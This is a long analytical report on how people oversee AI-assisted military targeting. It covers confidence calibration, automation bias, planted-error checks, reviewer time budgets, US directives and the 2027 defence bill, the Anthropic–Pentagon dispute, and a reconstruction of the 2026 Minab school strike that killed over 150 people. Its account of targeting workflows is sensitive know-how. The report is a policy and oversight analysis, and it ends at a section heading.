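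People disagree about what phrases that express confidence mean, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each phrase as a spread of probabilities rather than a single one. The researchers' software corrects a model's confidence using questions with known answers, looks up phrases with a similar spread, and rewrites the answer to include them. This improved calibration by up to 58 percent. But the researchers used language models instead of human readers to score the phrases, so the method still needs to be tested with people, preferably the officers who would use it.

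A number is the only one of these forms that staff can compare directly with a threshold such as 0.90. Yeh and colleagues cite research showing that people find numerical probabilities hard to reason with, so the display could give the record behind the figure: "Of the last 100 detections like this one in this theatre, 90 were right." None of the military experiments above compared showing confidence as a number with showing it in words or not showing it at all, so a force would have to run that comparison itself.

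Showing a range with the confidence number indicates how much evidence supports it. If 90 of 100 similar detections were right, the true rate probably lies between about 82 and 95 percent. If 9 of 10 were right, the rate is still 90 percent, but the range is about 55 to nearly 100 percent. The case for showing a range is based on this arithmetic, not on experiments with reviewers. If testers have checked the software in the current theatre, a sensible display would show the number, its range and the record behind it. Otherwise, it would label the confidence as untested.

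Designers should be careful about adding explanations, because they can increase trust without improving judgement. Additional text had this effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, and in the Israeli experiments additional information made people as willing to rely on software as on officers. An explanation makes review worse if it raises approval of right and wrong proposals equally, so testers should measure the two approval rates separately. Links to the original image and reports are safer than a longer argument from the model because the reviewer can check the evidence directly.

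### Judging before seeing the software's answer

Some researchers recommend that reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's. A simple calculation shows what this can achieve. Suppose there are two possible labels, the software is right on 900 of 1,000 objects, and a reviewer working without it is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

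| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 720 | 180 |
| Software wrong | 80 | 20 |

The reviewer and the software agree on 740 of the 1,000 objects, and 720 of those labels, or 97 percent, are right. The 260 disagreements contain 80 of the software's 100 errors, so the staff can spend extra time on those objects. If the reviewer sees the software's label first and accepts it, they agree on all 1,000 objects, but the labels are still only 90 percent accurate.

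The benefit shrinks if the software and the reviewer rely on the same faulty record. If that record causes 40 of the software's errors and misleads the reviewer in all 40 cases, they agree on 52 wrong labels instead of 20, and only 93 percent of the agreed labels are right.

Experiments don't yet show how much it matters whether reviewers see the software's answer before or after making their own judgment. Participants in the aircraft studies always answered before they saw any advice, so those studies can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it first. Steyvers and colleagues' participants always saw the model's answer first, but they had a different task and little relevant knowledge. A force could settle the question fairly cheaply by hiding the software's label from half of its reviewers in an exercise and comparing the two groups' errors.

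Nobody can search hundreds of kilometres of imagery without the software, so reviewers can't find objects independently of it. But once the software has marked an object, the display can hide the label while the reviewer identifies it. An analyst checking a summary of forty reports could read a few of the originals first, though doing this for every summary would use up most of the time the software saves.

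### Planting known errors

A staff can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by secretly giving them proposals it knows are wrong. If it plants 10 a day for 30 days and reviewers catch 150 of the 300, the catch rate is about 50 percent, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin of error would be more than 20 points.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. The evidence is indirect. Studies of automation have found that people detect more failures when a system is less reliable, and planting errors makes the system look less reliable than it is. Holding people responsible for accuracy also seems to help. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A headquarters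 encourages this bias when it rewards reviewers for the number of targets they clear.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the worked example, reviewers correctly reject 30 wrong targets a day. If they also catch half of the planted errors, the staff might conclude that there were 60 real errors and that 30 passed. The true number is 70, because the planted errors were of a kind reviewers could see, while the outdated record causes errors they can't. To measure those too, testers would have to plant old entries for places whose current use they have confirmed independently.

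Reviewing ten planted proposals a day takes about 1 percent of the staff's time. A much more serious problem is that someone might treat a planted target as real. The software must therefore block planted targets from every list that reaches a commander or a weapon, and testers must check that the block works before they plant anything.

### Which sources a reviewer can consult

The worked example assumes that reviewers can't tell the record is outdated. Intelligence records may have caused a similar failure at the school in Minab. More time doesn't help in such a case if the reviewer spends it rereading the same record.

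A better display would show when and how someone last confirmed the entry. The staff could then require at least one recent source independent of the record, such as a new image or a report from someone near the site. They would also have to trace where each source got its information, since several databases may have copied the same entry.

Language models can make that tracing harder. The computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns in Washington Technology's article that text from these models loses the signs of who wrote it, which readers use to judge information. Two reports from one unreliable informant may look like two independent accounts once a model has rewritten both in the same style. Reviewers therefore need the original reports, with names or codes for the sources, and enough time to read them.

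Reviewers also can't question what the software filters out before they see it. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this filtering from automation bias, in which the commander at least sees the alternatives. None of the experiments above tested the effect of filtering. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

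Random checks can reveal some omissions. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, proposes 1,000 as targets and dismisses 9,000. If analysts check a random 300 of the dismissed objects and find three launchers, they can estimate that the software missed about 90 in total. To check summaries, they could pick 20 proposals at random each day, search all reports on the surrounding area, and count how often the summary left out something about civilians.

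### Time and second reviewers

If 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day, they have 14,400 minutes between them. That leaves 14.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets, far more than the 20 seconds that journalists reported for some of Israel's Lavender targets. But this assumes that nobody takes a break, hands over a shift or discusses a difficult case. If each reviewer spends two hours a day on these, the time per target falls to 12 minutes.

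Fourteen minutes is ample time to compare a clear image with a label, but probably not to find and read reports on who now lives in a building. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 480 targets a day, and the other 520 have to wait. A force that insists on clearing all 1,000 is in effect choosing a weaker check. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

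Reviewers can use their time better by spending more of it on doubtful targets. If they spend 36 minutes on each of the 200 targets the software is least confident about and 9 minutes on each of the other 800, the total is still 14,400 minutes. This works only if the software's confidence is well calibrated. It also does little to catch outdated records, because the software may be very confident about an entry that nobody has questioned for years. Staff should therefore also give extra time to old records and to buildings that look civilian.

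A common proposal is to have a second person review every target, but with the same 20 people, this would shorten each review to 7.2 minutes. If both reviewers work independently and each catches 40 percent of the 60 detectable errors, about 22 errors pass, compared with 30 for a single reviewer who catches half. If the shorter time lowers each reviewer's catch rate below 29 percent, more errors pass than with a single reviewer. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task, since each expects the other to notice problems, so the second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. Neither reviewer can catch the 40 errors from the outdated record without another source.

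### When better software weakens control

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long warned that more reliable software can make human control worse, even though it seems like it should make a targeting process safer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask a person to check whether the machine is doing it properly.

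Software may combine more data than a reviewer can check in the time available. People can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the software has been right for weeks, reviewers come to expect that it always will be, and they lose the skill of doing the task themselves because they no longer practise it. In the worked example, each of the 20 reviewers sees 50 targets per shift, and five of those targets are wrong. If better software made only 10 errors a day in total, each reviewer would see a wrong target on average once every two shifts.

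Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review of experimental evidence by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Poor software causes less of this bias because its frequent mistakes keep people alert. The most dangerous system is good enough to win people's trust but still makes serious mistakes.

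Defenders of this argument conclude that a person should be limited to monitoring software in a high-stakes task only if the software is considerably better than a skilled human. Otherwise, they would keep people actively involved by giving them whole parts of the task that people do better. New Zealand's accident insurer instead designed its software to approve simple claims but not to decline any, so staff decide every claim that might be turned down. Similarly, military software could hold back a target near a school on its own, but a person would make every decision to move a target forward.

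The main reply is that fewer errors can do less harm even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the worked example, 70 wrong targets pass review. If new software makes only 20 errors a day, no more than 20 can pass, even if reviewers approve everything. If it makes 80 and reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 10 percent, 72 pass, two more than before. For the same number of proposals, more reliable software can lead to more wrong approvals only if it still makes more than 70 errors. The warning about control therefore applies mainly to modest improvements.

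That reply holds only while the number of targets stays the same. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human staff that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If 10 percent of the staff's proposals and 1 percent of the system's are wrong, the staff makes 10 errors a year and the system makes about 180. Shereshevsky is concerned instead that striking all the system's targets could cause far more destruction than before, even if every one were lawful, because armed forces have never had to attack everything the law allows.

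The reply also depends on errors arriving at a steady rate. Software that makes 20 errors a day for six months may make 400 on the day the enemy puts out new decoys, after its reviewers have stopped expecting any. A force can prepare by continuing to plant errors while the software is performing well, and by giving reviewers fewer targets to clear if their catch rate falls below a preset threshold.

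## Deciding whether a system may be used

Once a force knows how often its software and reviewers together make mistakes, someone has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable, and for which missions. In the United States, several people share that decision. Senior Pentagon officials approve autonomous weapons, test offices report on how systems perform, lawyers review whether their use is legal, and commanders decide how their staffs use tools such as Maven. The written rules are strict for weapons that can attack without a further human decision, but much looser for software that recommends targets to a person.

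### Scope, data and people

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) ask commanders, before using a decision support system, to examine its scope, its data, and how people work with it.

A system has a clear scope if its users know which tasks and conditions it suits. Software that works out which areas a sniper could see from a given point has a single task, and testers can check its results against the terrain. Scope is harder to define for predictions, because no amount of data removes all uncertainty. Even if a thousand tosses show that a coin is fair, nobody can predict the next toss, and an enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way. Probasco and colleagues would therefore give predictions extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physical laws, like forecasts of where a ballistic missile will land.

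The training data must also support the system's conclusions. Enemies hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so developers have few examples of it. A force's data on its own units is uneven too, because some units have poor communications and a single sensor can produce a disproportionate amount of data from one area. Simulated data can fill gaps for missiles and tanks, because engineers can test their physics, but it works much less well for political behaviour.

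Operators may misunderstand an output such as "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", so researchers suggest stating instead that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. An organisation can also change how it uses a system without changing the software. Israel reportedly used its targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and stopped reviewing targets one by one afterwards. An approval should therefore cover the review procedure as well as the software, and lapse if the procedure changes.

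### A vehicle detector and a target-ranking model

The same questions are much easier to answer for a vehicle detector than for a language model that ranks targets.

| | Vehicle detector | Language model that ranks targets |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Finds launchers in one sensor's images of one region | Judges importance, which depends on the commander's changing aims |
| Data | Labelled images, though few of rare equipment | Reports of mixed age and quality, with no set of correct rankings |
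| Work for the reviewer | Compare a box with the image | Read the reports and look for targets the model left out |
| Evidence for approval | Share of confident detections that are right, and share of launchers missed | Factual errors, omissions, stability, and comparison with officers |
| Reason to test again | New sensor, region, season or decoys | Any of these, or a new model, prompt, aim or type of report |

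A commander could approve the detector for one sensor and region on the condition that it passes a weekly accuracy check. Suppose 90 percent of its most confident detections were right in tests. Each week, analysts compare 100 new high-confidence detections with a better source, and the commander suspends the detector if fewer than 85 are right. The chance of suspension in any week is about 4 percent if the detector's accuracy is still 90 percent, and about 99 percent if it has fallen to 75 percent.

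Testers have no comparable check for the ranking as a whole. Suppose the model ranks 20 targets and the force can strike five. Testers can run the model 20 times, with the reports in a different order each time, and count how often each target makes the top five. If a target makes it in only 11 runs, its place depends partly on chance. Even a target that makes it every time may be there because of an outdated record. Testers can also compare the ranking with those of experienced officers, but officers disagree with one another, and nobody learns what a different order of strikes would have achieved.

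A narrower task makes the language model easier to approve. The model could extract facts from the reports, such as when someone last saw a launcher at a site, and link each fact to its source. The commander would decide how much weight each kind of fact gets, and an ordinary program would calculate the ranking. Testers could mark the model's facts right or wrong, and officers could openly debate the commander's weights.

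Probasco and colleagues want each use of a language model limited to a defined set of tasks, though they do not object to the models as such. They criticise demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to drones. Testers may have checked one of those tasks thoroughly and another hardly at all, but the operator can try both in the same chat window.

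They also recommend five measures for units that use these systems. Commanders should set criteria for when a system may run and be able to withdraw it. Operators should qualify through training and examination, and the whole unit should pass repeated certification. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, record incidents, and share them with developers and other users. The recommendations don't specify what error rate a commander should accept. To decide that, someone still has to compare the harm from a wrongful strike with the harm from a missed target.

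### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

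That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the period and the type of target before launching the weapon. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

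The directive also requires realistic testing, including tests against an enemy who adapts, and measures to limit the probability and consequences of failure. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

Decision support largely falls outside these rules because it does not attack targets itself. If Maven proposes a building and an officer orders an aircraft to bomb it, the officer has selected the target and the aircraft's crew or operator attacks it. This distinction makes sense as long as the officer's judgement is independent. But if the officer has 20 seconds and only the software's summary to go on, the software may influence the choice of target almost as much as an autonomous weapon would, without having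 gone through the senior review required for such a weapon.

In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. This status gives a system stable long-term funding and a permanent management office. The order also moved responsibility for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Neither change shows how often Maven's detections are right in a given region.

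### The test offices

The services test their own equipment, but the Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether major systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

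A smaller office can still do good work if it focuses on fewer systems, and software can automate some tests. But AI adds to the workload because suppliers change their models often, and each new model needs a new round of tests.

### The 2027 defence bill

Several members of Congress have tried to use the annual defence authorisation act for 2027 to turn parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished on 10 June 2026, would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

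According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets and give people enough data to monitor it. The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. In its own summary, the committee describes the review process as covering "AI capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, which would go further than the directive.

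Much of the committee's text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require the Pentagon to plan tests of a system's "reliability, effectiveness, and suitability" to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Before fielding a system, the Pentagon would also need a way to detect changes in the environment, the input data or the system's use that could make it fail, such as a move from desert to jungle.

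Three details of the Coons-Reed bill could weaken it for targeting software. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so a lawyer could argue that a program that only recommends targets is exempt, even though other clauses cover AI capabilities. An approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant", but a retrained detector can look almost identical to the old one and be calibrated differently. The bill requires further testing after changes, but mainly to show that critical safety features still work. An AI capability counts as high-risk if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. Neither criterion mentions civilian deaths, although one stated purpose of the classification is to prevent them.

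The committee also adopted substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In Kelly's version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), the ability to stop a system guarantees human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". Under that qualification, a designer could build a weapon that nobody can recall and then argue that intervention was not appropriate for its design.

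The House Armed Services Committee addressed decision support more directly. Its version would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". It lists planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The guidelines would clearly cover a model that ranks targets and a language model whose summaries materially influence the choice of targets.

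In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate bill with the most specific check. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch many of the software's own errors, such as labelling a truck as a launcher. However, an outdated database entry is also a source that does not use AI. If the AI drew on that entry, staff could comply by checking the target against the record that caused the mistake. The rule would work better if it also required the source to be recent and independent.

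The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when senators voted 50 to 46 to begin considering it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to add robust safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its testing provisions include the operational test office's deputy directors and annual reports, a repository and regional hubs for testing, and an alternative test process for some programmes. The wording on human control from June and July is not law. Negotiators can drop or rewrite anything either committee proposed, and a provision will bind the Pentagon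 only if it is in the version both chambers pass and the president signs.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over whether a language model is reliable enough for weapons began over contract terms. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to seek AI contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside Maven, wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

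Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exclusion in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

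The Pentagon did not publicly argue that Claude was reliable enough. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he insisted on access to Claude for all lawful purposes and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

The two sides thus disagreed less about what Claude could do than about who should decide. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses, and it has reason to be cautious when the government is shrinking its own test office. But the military knows the mission and answers to elected officials, and it can fairly object to depending on a company that could refuse a use in the middle of a war. Neither side published an error rate for a particular weapon or the rate it would accept, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model was from being good enough.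 The Pentagon's standard of lawful use does not supply an acceptable error rate either, because the law of war does not set one.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the measures against the company "illegal and baseless". She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still let the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

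In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By mid-October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and a final ruling for either side would not establish whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

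The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Testers cannot apply Claude's test results to the models that replace it.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and situations of use, and it would require human supervision.

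Calibration is relevant to the first ban but would not be enough to satisfy it. If a weapon identifies vehicles with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.60, its users can predict that about 40 of every 100 identifications will be wrong, but not which ones. A commander would need to know both the error rate and where errors are likely to occur.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Many want a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Russia, India and the United States have resisted binding rules, and the United States has argued that the law of war already applies. The talks require consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, but its resolutions do not bind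 states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against.

These talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even a successful treaty might not cover Maven. The United States launched a broader declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision support and calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for training users to avoid automation bias. But it is voluntary, and each state decides what counts as rigorous.

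### The cost of delay

Caution can also kill people if it keeps a better tool out of use. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight of AI for targeting but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawmakers may find it hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice the shepherd, while Maven took less than one. Cases like this support that view.

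Commanders have always had to act on incomplete information. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that commanders need at least 40 percent of the information to decide, but often decide too late if they wait for more than 70 percent. The rule is about a single decision, whereas approving a tool commits a force to thousands of them.

The argument about delay depends on how likely the tool is to help. Suppose a staff makes 12 wrongful strikes a month without a new tool. A good tool would reduce this to 8, but a bad one would increase it to 20, and nobody yet knows which kind this is. If testing takes six months, waiting costs 24 wrongful strikes if the tool is good. Using it at once costs 48 extra if the tool is bad. If *p* is the probability that the tool is good, immediate use causes fewer wrongful strikes on average only when

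4 × *p* > 8 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be greater than two-thirds. A force that has never tested the tool in the theatre has little basis for claiming that probability. A fuller calculation would include the soldiers a tool might save and the enemy's gains from a delay, which could lower the threshold considerably.

There are usually options between using a tool immediately and waiting six months. A staff can run the tool beside its normal process and compare the two every day without acting on the tool's results. It can also start with tasks where errors do little harm, such as pointing cameras at possible launchers, and keep strikes for later. This produces evidence from the conditions that matter and gives the staff some of the benefit early. It also fits Probasco and colleagues' recommendation that commanders make every deployment reversible. Concern about delay is therefore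 a good reason to test faster and to use a tool early in low-risk tasks, but a much weaker reason to rely on an untested tool to choose what to bomb.

### Whether any rule requires calibration

None of these policies, bills or declarations sets a maximum calibration error or requires testers to compare a system's stated confidence with its results. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions. The Coons-Reed bill refers to accuracy, reliability and effectiveness, and the House committee's clause calls for guidelines without specifying a measure.

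An overconfident system could satisfy such requirements. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time meets a 90 percent accuracy requirement, even if it assigns every detection a confidence of 0.99.

The Pentagon could close this gap without a new law by requiring testers to report how often outputs are right at the confidence levels on which staff act, and how many cases each figure is based on. Testers would have to report this before approval and after every change of model or theatre. For a language model, the requirement would also have to specify how staff obtain the confidence. When there is no right answer, as with a complete ranking of targets, testers should have to report that no calibration figure exists, and the display should not show one.

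## Judging reliability from actual strikes

When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can trace the error to the step that failed. They first establish what was really at the site, then check each step from the approval back to the original record. They ask what information people and software had, and whether a correct result at that step would have prevented the strike. Most of the records they need are secret, so outsiders can often learn what kind of mistake a force made but seldom how common it is.

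In the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The best-known mistake was the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Nobody has published what was at the other 12,999 sites, so the error rate cannot be assumed to be 1 in 13,000.

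### How the Minab strike happened

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. The intended target was an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the following account depends on satellite images and on officials who spoke anonymously.

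Images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them. The New York Times (2026) found that workers had also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Yuan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, wrote that images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard.

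The main US target database did not reflect any of this. Staff still enter much of its data by hand, and its replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The building still had a military code when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed its data to Central Command, where officers used it to create the strike coordinates.

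Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, relays CNN's report that senior officers received messages warning that old intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The old database and its replacement both indicated that staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them. But Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. The Minab site was in a lower-priority group that they did not finish updating. Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

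Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg describes the software as informing a human decision, not ordering the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision, though this is his own assessment. No public account names that person.

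At about 9:40, teachers in Minab heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The Associated Press (2026) describes a man who collected his 10-year-old son and offered two young relatives a ride home. They declined because their own father was on the way. The man and his son left for a supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

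| Step | What could have stopped the strike | What the public doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Copying the 2019 note into the database | Who reviewed the site, and when |
| Warnings about old data | Software that blocks a target until staff update its entry | Who bypassed the warnings, and how many targets had one |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Comparing the entry with a recent image | Whether a commander asked for vetting |
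| Maven's recommendation | Withholding sites with old entries | What confidence it displayed, if any |
| Final human review | Opening a recent image or searching the web | What reviewers saw, and for how long |
| Approval | Postponing targets that nobody had rechecked | Who approved it, and what they knew |

### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182.

| Origin of the count | Killed | Details |
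|---|---|---|
| Airwars, as reported by AP | 157–168 | 123 children and 34 adults identified by name, 95–111 people injured |
| UN fact-finding mission, as reported by EconoTimes | 157 | Includes 123 children |
| Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* | At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents |
| UN communication of July 2026, as reported by EconoTimes | At least 168 | Based on information received, not a final count |
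| Iranian officials, as reported by The New York Times | At least 175 | Most of them children |
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

Airwars has the best-documented figure because it identified each person. The figure is also a minimum, since the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable and Iran has published no list of names. AP reports that Iranian state media put the total dead at 168, so the highest count may come from treating that total as the number of children.

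The number of missiles is also uncertain. The UN mission reported that two cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security reported three hits on the compound. AP could not establish how many hit the school itself.

### Whether people or software were to blame

The first detailed accounts attributed the mistake to people rather than AI. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound probably came from a list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the site 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a web search or a comparison of old and new images could have revealed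 the school. Officials had also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

Bloomberg's September account gave Maven a larger role. People involved in the internal review said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the failures that Bloomberg's sources described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

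These accounts are compatible, because Semafor's sources mainly explain where the false information came from, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it. Maven would have had no record of a military site there to recommend if the database had been correct, but the false entry would still have been on the list without Maven. In 1999, long before Maven, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had checked the site, and the resulting strike killed three people.

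The evidence against the database is therefore stronger than the evidence against the software. Bloomberg's sources had the advantage of being involved in the review, whereas some of Semafor's were describing how targeting usually works. But "too much trust" is hard to establish without knowing what reviewers did before and after Maven was introduced. If they opened recent images of 80 percent of sites before Maven and 30 percent afterwards, that would support the charge of overreliance. If they had always checked few sites, Maven's main effect would have been to put more sites through the same weak review.

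Staff cuts may have removed another check. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and linked this to cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that cuts there had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date.

The language model's role is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. A supplier can't investigate its model's errors without access to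 the military's logs.

### The unpublished inquiry

US forces normally assess the damage from an important strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the mission. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that Central Command had the results of the first two stages within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from those interviews.

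A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that a separate inquiry by an officer from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. That officer reportedly submitted a first version in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold the findings until after the November elections. By comparison, after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

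### Why a well-calibrated model would have failed too

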